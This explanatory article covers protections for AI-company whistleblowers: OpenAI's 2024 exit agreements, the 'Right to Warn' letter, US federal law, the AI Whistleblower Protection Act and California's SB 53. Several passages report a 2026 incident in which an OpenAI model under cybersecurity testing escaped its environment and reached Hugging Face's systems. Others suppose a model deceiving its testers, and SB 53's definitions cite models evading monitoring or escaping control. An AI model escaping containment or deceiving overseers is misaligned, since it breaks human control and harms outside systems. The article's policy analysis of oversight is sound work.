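# AI whistleblowers and safety cooperation between AI developers: protections, reporting channels and accountability

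## Why does oversight of AI depend on insiders, and what keeps them silent?

An AI whistleblower is a current or former worker at a company developing AI who reports wrongdoing or danger there to someone able to act on it. Most attention falls on frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Their employees are usually the first to learn what a new model can do and where its safeguards fail. Regulators, journalists and the public find out later or not at all, and they depend on an employee speaking up or the company deciding to share what it knows. The United States, home to most of these companies, has no single federal whistleblower law, and its legislators began drafting protections for AI workers only around 2024.

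### What employees can see

Staff at AI companies work with models that the public does not know exist. In September 2026, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than its public model Astra had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Outsiders heard about that model because OpenAI had good news to announce, and a company has less reason to announce a bad test result.

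Developers publish some of their safety findings, but unevenly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned from a panel of experts, cites a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on what they disclose. They averaged 47% on risks, 31% on their measures against those risks, and 15% on their models' effects once in use. The panel compares this with the tobacco industry, whose own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while its public statements stressed uncertainty. The comparison fits only in part, since AI companies openly acknowledge that their technology could be dangerous. But outsiders still don't know which model failed which test or what the company did next.

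*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a software company. The people running the evaluation were best placed to foresee such an escape.

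Employees can also see whether a company follows its own safety rules. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 (reprinted in the NZ Herald) that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained the unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo said the board learned of the tests and did nothing to stop a wider rollout. A Microsoft spokesperson disputed this at the time and said the tests had used no OpenAI model. Readers could not check either account because the two companies held the approvals and test records.

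Other fields show how much enforcement can depend on insiders. Whistleblower tips accounted for nearly $53 billion, or around 70%, of the civil fraud money that the US government recovered from 1987 to 2023, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. But civil fraud is a clear offence, and a statute pays informants a share of the recovery, so the figure is a poor guide to how many AI employees would report a danger without a clear offence or a reward. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers in 15 industries and found that at least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders. Oversight of AI may depend on insiders even more. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) argues that employees will detect risks better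 than a regulator could, because the technology changes so fast and so few people outside the companies understand it.

### What whistleblower law protects

A protected disclosure is a report that the law protects a worker for making. Whether the protection applies depends on who makes the report, what it contains and who receives it. The law protects the worker against retaliation, which is any harm an employer does to a worker because of the report, such as dismissal, demotion or a lawsuit. This protection usually comes after the harm, when a worker who wins a retaliation case gets money or their old job back.

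Most whistleblower laws do not require workers to be right. Under the "reasonable belief" standard, they need only have reasonable grounds for their concern. This matters for AI because many warnings are predictions. An engineer who warns that a model could help someone build a weapon may never learn whether the warning was correct, especially if the company fixes the problem in time. *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025), from the legal research institute LawAI, shows how the wording varies between statutes: US government employees must "reasonably believe" that their disclosure shows a danger, while railway workers must report a hazard "in good faith", which emphasizes the worker's honesty.

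A whistleblower law has to define who may report, what they may report, and to whom. The main dispute about who may report is over contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The California panel noted that covering them would strengthen accountability but also cost more, since developers might need extra reporting channels. Some laws cover only reports of illegal acts, while others also cover reports of serious danger. The Whistleblowing International Network gives California's general law as an example of the first kind and New York's as an example of the second. Laws also distinguish between reports to a manager and reports to a regulator, a legislator or a newspaper. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that protection depends on all of these factors together. A contractor who tells a journalist about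 a reckless but lawful experiment could fall outside the law for all three reasons.

### How contracts and equity deter a report

Even workers protected by law have usually signed contracts that restrict what they can disclose. The most common is the non-disclosure agreement, which forbids revealing a company's confidential information. Such agreements are standard at many technology companies for ordinary reasons, such as keeping training methods from rivals. But confidential information covers much more than trade secrets, so the agreements also apply to failed safety tests. Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, points out in the commentary *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that it includes any nonpublic information about the company, even internal discussions and safety systems that give no competitive advantage.

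Before reporting a danger, a worker has to guess whether a court would enforce such an agreement against them. In an online discussion of OpenAI's contracts that simeon_c started, one participant said that people who have signed are uncomfortable navigating the legal ambiguity, so they share almost nothing about the organisation.

A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even with public information. Someone who has also signed a confidentiality agreement can't reveal what happened inside the company either.

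Pay can also keep insiders silent. Business Insider notes that equity, meaning shares or units that represent shares, often makes up most of a technology company employee's compensation. It normally vests, or becomes the worker's own, in stages. A worker who leaves or loses the job forfeits whatever has not yet vested, so dismissal can cost far more than a salary. Vested equity should be safe unless a contract lets the company take it back, but the owner may still be unable to sell it. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, interviewed Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in July 2026 with about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until after the company's stock market listing and a further waiting period. He called them a "huge proportion" of his net worth. Ho had just said publicly that AI companies were overvalued, so locked-up shares do not silence everybody. Still, a former employee in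 that position who publishes a damaging warning may be reducing the value of their own savings.

Beri and Baker found that people have good reason to fear reporting. In their sample, employers retaliated in 57 to 67% of cases, and reporting harmed the whistleblower's career prospects in 43 to 57%. These rates are probably distorted because the sample consists of famous cases in which the report got through. It also includes hardly anyone who stayed silent.

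### The OpenAI exit agreements of 2024

OpenAI combined these pressures in a single document. From at least 2017, the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, according to the forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) stresses that the ban covered publicly known facts. Signers also promised to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever", and accepted liability for all damages OpenAI might incur if they broke the agreement. Employees who held equity risked losing their vested shares if they refused to sign. A former employee who left when OpenAI was purely a nonprofit said that the threat to equity applied only to people employed after 2019.

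The post's compilers estimated that over 500 people may have signed the agreement. Some of them had moved on to jobs in safety evaluation or AI policy, where their opinion of OpenAI would have been useful. Because the agreement was secret, nobody could tell whether a former employee who stayed silent had no complaints or had promised not to voice them.

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance. He told its chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company should "pivot to safety", saw little change, and resigned in April 2024, writing to his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". He then declined to sign the exit agreement, though he stood to lose his vested equity by refusing. He valued the equity at roughly $1.7 million; TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts it at about $2 million, and Sayidali and colleagues at "nearly $2 million". In the discussion that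 simeon_c started, Kokotajlo estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

His refusal preserved a fairly narrow freedom. He could criticise OpenAI but could not disclose what he had learned there, because he still owed the company the confidentiality he had promised on joining. He said he wanted to remain able to criticise it in future, and did not yet know what he would want to say.

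In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported on the agreements, and OpenAI backed down within days. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces a statement in which Altman wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", that OpenAI had never taken any back, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 with Altman's signature on them, which cast doubt on his claim that he had not known. On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", according to a CNBC story carried by NBC Los Angeles. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except where the promise was mutual. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised in Bloomberg's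 *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Kokotajlo kept his equity, according to the entry *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

One former employee wanted to acknowledge the release publicly, but noticed that the promise to keep the agreement secret still seemed to apply, and wrote to the company for permission.

It is hard to say how much criticism the agreements suppressed. A former OpenAI employee who had moved to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, commented on the *Non-Disparagement Canaries* post that the threat of financial penalties had never affected any decision, and that legal advice suggested the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. The same person thought that ordinary confidentiality agreements, and the informal ways a company can make life difficult for critics and their colleagues, were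 bigger obstacles to criticism on safety grounds. If that is right, the restriction OpenAI dropped was more shocking but less effective than the confidentiality agreements it kept. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage for OpenAI's decision to drop the restriction, and observe that the law offered Kokotajlo "scant protection".

### The "Right to Warn" letter and the gap between dangerous and illegal

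On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen signers were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. All four who were then still at OpenAI signed anonymously. They called on AI companies to accept four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
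2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns about risks with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, and let staff raise such concerns with those bodies or with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

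The fourth request is the most demanding for a company. The signers accepted that employees should first try an adequate anonymous process once one existed, but said employees should remain free to go to the public until then. OpenAI replied that it already had ways for employees to express concerns, including an anonymous hotline. This did not answer the signers' complaint that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address those concerns.

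They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they centre on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face escape and warned a government body. It is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee, because the danger was plain but a legal violation was not. Unlike an accountant who finds a false invoice, an AI researcher who finds that a model deceives its testers may have no offence to point to.

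A known remedy is to protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law. US government employees have had that protection for decades, and a few states extend something like it to private workers. Bills now before Congress would give AI workers nationwide the same protection. The gap in protection also shrinks whenever legislators impose a new safety duty on developers, because breaching the duty is then illegal.

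Companies object that wide protection invites abuse. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored California's frontier AI law, told the San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people would increase the number who use the protection unfairly, and that developers had a legitimate worry about trade secrets. The objection is stronger against unrestricted publication than against confidential reports to a regulator. The signers accepted limits to protect intellectual property, and Senator Chuck Grassley, who introduced one of the federal bills, says in remarks published by his office that he does not mean to end companies' right to confidentiality.

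### Two routes out of a company

Safety knowledge can leave a developer in two ways: an employee can report it, or the developer can share it with a rival or an independent evaluator, an outside organisation that the developer allows to test its models or examine its conduct. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI allowed researchers from two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine internal records, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Their report clarified the scale of the attack, though they called their investigation "brief".

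When a company shares information with outside evaluators, it chooses who receives it, how much they see and for how long. Evaluators can therefore see far more than one employee could safely take out of the building, but only while the company wants them there. An employee can disclose information without the company's permission, but bears the risk alone. The two routes can overlap. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, including the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. He said he had lost his job over how he communicated with METR, while OpenAI said all three had mishandled sensitive information.

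## What does US federal law protect now, and what would the bills in Congress change?

Congress has not passed a whistleblower law specific to AI. Federal law protects an employee who warns about a dangerous model only if the warning is covered by a statute on another subject, such as fraud on investors, trade secrets or misconduct in government. Three proposals in Congress would explicitly protect AI workers.

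### Securities law

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who tell a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress about securities fraud, shareholder fraud or violations of the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that employees of publicly traded companies with AI products may qualify.

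An engineer at Google could therefore report the company for telling investors that a model had passed a safety test it had failed. If Google had told investors nothing about the test, the engineer would have to argue that the failure was important enough that shareholders needed to know.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act mostly does not cover employees of private companies, and OpenAI had still not listed its shares in July 2026. Similar limits have defeated many whistleblowers, as *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) recounts. The Department of Labor dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the complainant worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court extended the protection to employees of a listed company's contractors. That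 ruling might help employees of a private developer that works for a listed company, though the fraud would presumably still have to affect the listed company's shareholders.

Under a provision of Sarbanes-Oxley that applies to every employer, anyone who retaliates against a person for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence can go to prison for up to ten years. The provision does not protect an employee who takes the same information to a member of Congress.

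The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers private companies too, since they also sell securities to investors. It lets the SEC pay informants between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. Informants do not have to work for the company, but they must report to the SEC. In 2018, the Supreme Court ruled that the act's protection against retaliation does not cover people who report only to their employer.

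Under Dodd-Frank the SEC also wrote Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Sayidali and colleagues value the rule because the agreement itself is the offence, so the SEC can act even if the agreement kept nobody silent. The SEC brought a record number of these cases in fiscal year 2024, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. It has also brought cases against private companies. In 2023 the energy company Monolith Resources paid $225,000 to settle one over exit agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards.

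### The SEC complaint about OpenAI

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about similar terms. They wrote to the SEC's chair that OpenAI's agreements made staff waive their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for every improper agreement. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Sam Altman that year about the company's allegedly illegal agreements, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

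No penalty seems to have followed. Sayidali et al. and Gitau et al. discussed the SEC's enforcement of the rule in the summer of 2026, and neither mentioned a case against OpenAI, which would have been their best example. The SEC seldom comments on open investigations, so one may be under way.

Even a successful case would have done little to protect safety warnings. A company can satisfy Rule 21F-17 by adding a contract clause that exempts reports to the SEC. Under the rule, the same contract could still forbid staff from telling a health agency that a model could help someone make a pathogen.

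### Trade secrets and government work

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 deals with part of that problem. A person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, is immune from liability under federal and state trade-secret law. An employee of an AI developer could therefore give a regulator confidential test results that pointed to a crime, but disclosing results that showed only a danger would not qualify. The immunity also covers only trade-secret claims, so the employer could still dismiss the employee.

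The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 already protects federal employees who report dangers, even when no law has been broken. A government scientist who tested an AI model and reported that it was dangerous could rely on the Act, but it doesn't cover the engineer who built the model at a private company.

Companies that work for the government are a partial exception. The defence authorisation act for 2013 protects employees of federal contractors and grant recipients who report, among other wrongs, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Several frontier developers sell to federal agencies, so some of their staff may already have the protection that AI whistleblowers are asking for. But the rest of the statute is about the misuse of government contracts and money, so a court might refuse to apply it to a research model that the government never bought.

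Congress is still adding to the protections for contractors' workers. On 21 May 2026 the Senate passed S. 4631, which is meant to protect these workers when a federal employee orders retaliation against them (Congressional Record, *Senate Floor*, 2026). For example, an official embarrassed by a worker's warning might ask the company to remove that worker.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

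Congress has often written whistleblower laws for new or risky industries. Princeton CITP cites the laws for nuclear energy in 1978 and for airlines later. Senator Grassley and five other senators from both parties proposed a similar law for AI on 15 May 2025. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a release from his office, lists Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Ted Lieu (D) as sponsors of a companion bill in the House.

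The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, would cover employees and independent contractors, whether current or former. Their employer can be any business or person engaged in commerce that pays them for work. It can be any size and need not develop AI. For example, a hospital technician who reported that the hospital was ignoring dangerous errors by a diagnostic system could qualify. The bill excludes common products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors and map navigation.

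Workers could report three things:

- a violation of federal law during the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI;
- a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

A reasonable belief is enough for all three. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) considers the protection for reports of danger the most important part of the bill.

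Courts have interpreted "substantial and specific danger" in cases about federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues emphasise that judges have not required a catastrophe, which makes the standard much easier to meet than the "catastrophic" threshold in California's SB 53. But judges do consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. A federal appeals court set out those factors in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), and its test does not protect warnings about harm that could happen only under speculative or improbable conditions. The case concerned the chief of the US Park Police, who had told a newspaper that staff shortages were making parks and a busy road less safe, and who eventually got her job back.

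The standard therefore suits some AI warnings much better than others. An employee who reported that a model due for release next month gave usable instructions for making a pathogen would probably meet it. An employee who feared that the company's research would lead within ten years to systems nobody could control would have more trouble, because that harm, though potentially far greater, is distant and disputed.

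Gitau and colleagues object to the bill's wording about a failure to respond, which they say appears in no other federal whistleblower law. They argue that workers would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. This probably overstates the burden, because the bill also protects information about conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" to be a violation. A worker who was wrong about the response could therefore still be protected. They are right that nobody yet knows what an "appropriate" response is, and that courts may take years to decide.

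S. 1792 would protect workers who report to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, it would protect reports to a supervisor or to anyone the worker reasonably believes has authority to investigate or stop the problem. It would also protect people who testify or assist in an official investigation. The bill does not cover reports to journalists, the public, or independent evaluators such as METR, so it would not protect an OpenAI employee who told METR about a danger without permission.

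Employers could not dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist, harass or otherwise discriminate against a worker for making a protected report. The ban would also cover the terms of "post-employment", which could matter to former employees who still hold shares.

A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, under the procedure that Congress wrote for airline workers. The worker would have to show only that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's action. To win, the employer would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. If the department took more than 180 days to reach a final decision, and the worker had not delayed it in bad faith, the worker could sue in federal court and have a jury decide.

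LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026), a summary on a bill-tracking site, says workers have "up to 10 years to bring a claim", which may be too generous. The bill allows a lawsuit within six years of the retaliation, or three years from when the worker learned the relevant facts, with a maximum of ten. But the airline procedure gives workers 90 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and the bill does not clearly replace that deadline. A worker who waited a year could be too late to complain and have no other way into court.

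Workers who win would get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes their legal costs. The department or the court could add any other appropriate remedy. No contract could take these rights away, and a company could not force workers into private arbitration before they sought relief. The limit on contracts would help AI employees considerably, because a company could not use a broad confidentiality agreement to defeat a claim under the bill.

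Under the bill, someone who exposed a dangerous AI model would get at most their job back and compensation, with no cash award. Another Senate bill, S. 1473, would create an incentive programme for people who report violations of US export controls, according to the Congressional Record, so someone who exposed the smuggling of AI chips might earn a reward.

### Where the proposals stand

S. 1792 went to the Senate committee responsible for labour on the day Grassley introduced it. Soon afterwards, 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center and Encode AI, wrote to the committee's chair in support. LegisLetter recorded no further action by June 2026 and no new co-sponsor for 258 days. Only one of the committee's 23 members had co-sponsored the bill. LegisLetter lists one organisation lobbying on it, the software industry's trade group BSA, but does not give the group's position.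 Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) showed that the House version had not moved past introduction either.

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons then tried a faster route, filing nearly identical protections on 24 June 2026 as an amendment, SA 6115, to the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, so supporters of stalled bills often try to attach them to it. The Congressional Record (2026) lists SA 6115 among more than 200 amendments submitted that day. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", so senators could call it up later but had not debated it. A later issue of the Congressional Record shows that senators were still filing amendments to the defence bill on 13 July.

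Both S. 1792 and the amendment protect independent contractors as well as employees, though Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with this extension. The amendment's main advantage is that it is more likely to get a vote.

*The Great American AI Act* (2026), from Obernolte's office, is still a discussion draft, dated 2 June 2026, so a member has to introduce it before Congress can vote on it. Section 113 contains its whistleblower protections, but the draft also deals with cybersecurity, employment forecasts and help for displaced workers, and a dispute over any of these could hold up section 113. Sayidali and colleagues support it more cautiously than the other two proposals, calling it a step forward only "to an extent".

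None of the three proposals had reached a vote by 20 August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues published their article. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. House and Senate negotiators usually settle the final defence bill in December and can add provisions at that stage, so the amendment is the most likely of the three to become law before the deadline.

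### What the bills leave out

Supporters' main criticism of the bill is that it is too narrow. On *A Right to Warn*, a Lawfare podcast episode about the bill, Charlie Bullock of LawAI said that it was not a giveaway to industry and that, if anything, it did not go far enough. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch identify three gaps. They write as advocates, since Koch runs AIWI, which helps AI whistleblowers find lawyers and money. All three also co-wrote the analysis by Gitau and colleagues, so the two critiques do not independently confirm each other.

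The bills leave a gap for people who are still deciding whether to report. They stop a company from using a confidentiality agreement against a whistleblower, but the company may still ask everyone to sign it. A March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that sweeping agreements discourage reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. Gitau and colleagues propose a clause like Rule 21F-17 that would make it illegal to impose or maintain such an agreement. Honest companies could comply easily by adding an exception for protected reports to their contracts. The clause would also have applied to OpenAI's exit agreements from the day the company first used them.

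The bills also leave out people whom the developer does not pay. Developers rely on outside researchers to test their models, but they control these researchers' access and can suspend the account of an academic who finds something embarrassing. The bills may also leave out staff of evaluation organisations who see a developer report only its favourable test results, because they work for the evaluator, which may have an unpaid partnership with the developer. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. That would cover most professional evaluators, but not the independent researchers who probe public models without permission, whom Sayidali and colleagues also worry about.

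The remaining gap in S. 1792 is that it doesn't mention equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57% is equity. Courts disagree about whether unvested equity counts as lost pay, and in one recent case, *Shah v. Skillz*, the court held that stock options are not wages. If a court counted only salary, double back pay for a year out of work would be about $480,000 to $620,000. That is roughly one year's ordinary pay, although the doubling is meant to leave the worker better off and deter the employer. The award would also exclude any rise in the value of the shares.

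Sayidali and colleagues think one sentence expressly defining the taking back of equity as retaliation could remove the uncertainty. That sentence wouldn't cover a company that lets a critic keep their shares but excludes them from a share sale. Employees of private companies often depend on company-organised sales to turn their shares into money. The bill's general ban on discrimination after employment might cover such an exclusion, but a worker would have to go to court to find out.

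Gitau and colleagues add several smaller proposals. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens whose visas depend on their employer, so being fired can force them to leave the country. The proposals would let them stay and work while their complaint is pending. They would also protect reports that a company had broken a state AI law, because the states are currently passing more AI rules than Congress. Another proposal would protect people who go public when other channels have failed, or when the danger is serious and imminent. The "Right to Warn" signers asked companies for something similar in 2024. Gitau and colleagues call it unprecedented in the United States to let employees go directly to the public, but federal employees can have such protection, as the case of the Park Police chief shows, unless the information is classified or a law specifically forbids its release. Extending it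 to private AI companies may be the hardest of their proposals to pass.

### The case against a broad standard

OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* supports S. 1792 but accepts that legislators must weigh disclosure against companies' legitimate interest in their trade secrets. Another argument for a narrower standard is that experts at the same company often disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and most decisions to release one leave some risk. An employee who lost an argument about a release could sincerely believe that the company had failed to respond to a danger. They could then send details of the model's weaknesses to any of the 535 members of Congress, whose offices have little experience of protecting such information. If the company later dismissed the employee for poor work, it would need clear and convincing evidence that the report had not caused the dismissal.

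Companies might respond to S. 1792 by letting fewer people see test results or by writing less down. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, discusses a separate proposal for a programme to report AI incidents at the Department of Defense. It suggests that contractors may hesitate to share unfinished models with the government if those models are subject to broad reporting rules, particularly alongside whistleblower protections. If frontier developers reacted to S. 1792 in the same way, fewer employees and officials would be able to notice a danger.

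The bill would also burden ordinary businesses, because it applies to any employer whose workers report a problem with AI. In its advice to employers, *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, Fisher Phillips expects them to revise their reporting channels, confidentiality agreements and training, and says that a thorough and consistent personnel process is among the best defences. A large AI developer can do this easily, but a small company that has only bought an AI product may not have a personnel department.

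The bill answers part of this case. It protects reports to officials and managers but not publication, so a rival would not normally see the trade secrets. A belief is reasonable only if an informed person could hold it on the same facts, and the danger has to be specific, which excludes general unease about AI. Since 2013, Congress has also protected contractors' employees who report substantial and specific dangers, so the standard is not new to private companies. The worry about secrecy inside companies is harder to answer, since nobody has tried such a law at AI developers.

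The disputed words about a failure to respond are also a concession to companies. Without them, an employee could claim protection for reporting a danger that the company had already found and was fixing. Gitau and colleagues would accept that result, because the existing law for federal employees works the same way. If the words stay, employees will have to judge whether the company's response is good enough, though many will never see what the company decided to do.

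## What do California, New York and Illinois protect?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI developers since September 2025. California's is in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. The California and Illinois laws include whistleblower protections. New York relies on a general whistleblower law that covers workers in every industry and protects more people than California's new law does.

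### Which employees SB 53 protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large" frontier developer and has extra duties. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed OpenAI and xAI as the only companies publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, and OpenAI as the only large developer. Other companies have probably passed the threshold since, because developers keep training bigger models.

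Most of SB 53 concerns what developers must publish and report to the state. Its whistleblower protections are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the state's Labor Code, and they mainly help "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), or tampering with them, that causes death, injury or property damage;
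- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A covered employee may report that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules. They may also report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk", even if it has broken no law. In both cases, the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the report is true.

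It is unclear how many people count as covered employees. The institute notes that the term could include everyone who works on information security, since stolen weights can lead to a critical safety incident. It could also include only the few safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. A court may have to settle this, and until then many employees must guess whether they qualify before they report a danger.

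Other employees can still rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law. It protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the employer has broken a law and who reports this to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. It does not protect employees who report a danger that involves no violation of the law.

SB 53 made section 1102.5 more useful by giving developers new duties. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, called a frontier AI framework, and follow it. Developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If OpenAI committed in its framework to running a test before each release and skipped it, any OpenAI employee in California could report the violation, even if the model later proved harmless. The institute considers this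 increase in reportable problems SB 53's major success. But each company writes its own framework, so employees have fewer violations to report if their company commits to less.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

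- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out some very large harms. If a criminal used a model to attack a hospital network, the attack would not qualify, no matter how many patients died, because a human directed it. Hundreds of deaths that a model caused in separate accidents might not qualify either, because no single incident would be large enough.

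SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. In *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) objects that the atomic bomb tests in Nevada were lawful and still killed people. The exclusion could matter because the Department of Defense announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025.

Under section 1107.2, a fall in the value of equity does not count as property damage. The whistleblower chapter mentions property damage only when it defines catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents, so the section prevents a crash in a company's share price from counting as a catastrophe. The San Francisco Public Press took it to mean that whistleblowers cannot sue over lost share value, which is probably a misreading. SB 53 doesn't mention companies taking back a whistleblower's equity, so a court would have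 to decide whether that is retaliation.

### Who can receive a report

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Covered employees can also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. SB 53 does not list journalists or independent evaluators, so it would not protect an OpenAI employee who told METR about a danger.

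SB 53's list of protected recipients has other gaps. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services, but SB 53 does not protect covered employees who report a danger to that office if no law has been broken. The institute adds that "federal authority" is undefined and may not include members of Congress, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. An employee could therefore make a protected report about a dangerous model to an official who may be unable to stop its release.

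Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel for covered employees to report what they believe in good faith to be a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone accused in the report.

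An employee can use the channel if they act in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects only those with reasonable cause for their belief. Someone who was sincere but had weak evidence could lose their job if the company identified them. SB 53 does not forbid the company from trying to find out who wrote a report, and on a small safety team the details might be enough. The company could also let its own lawyers, who owe their duty to the company, run the channel.

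### What an employee can do about retaliation

Developers may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. OpenAI, for example, could still require confidentiality agreements, but it could not use one to stop a safety tester from reporting to the Attorney General. Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, either through workplace notices or through a yearly written notice that each of them acknowledges.

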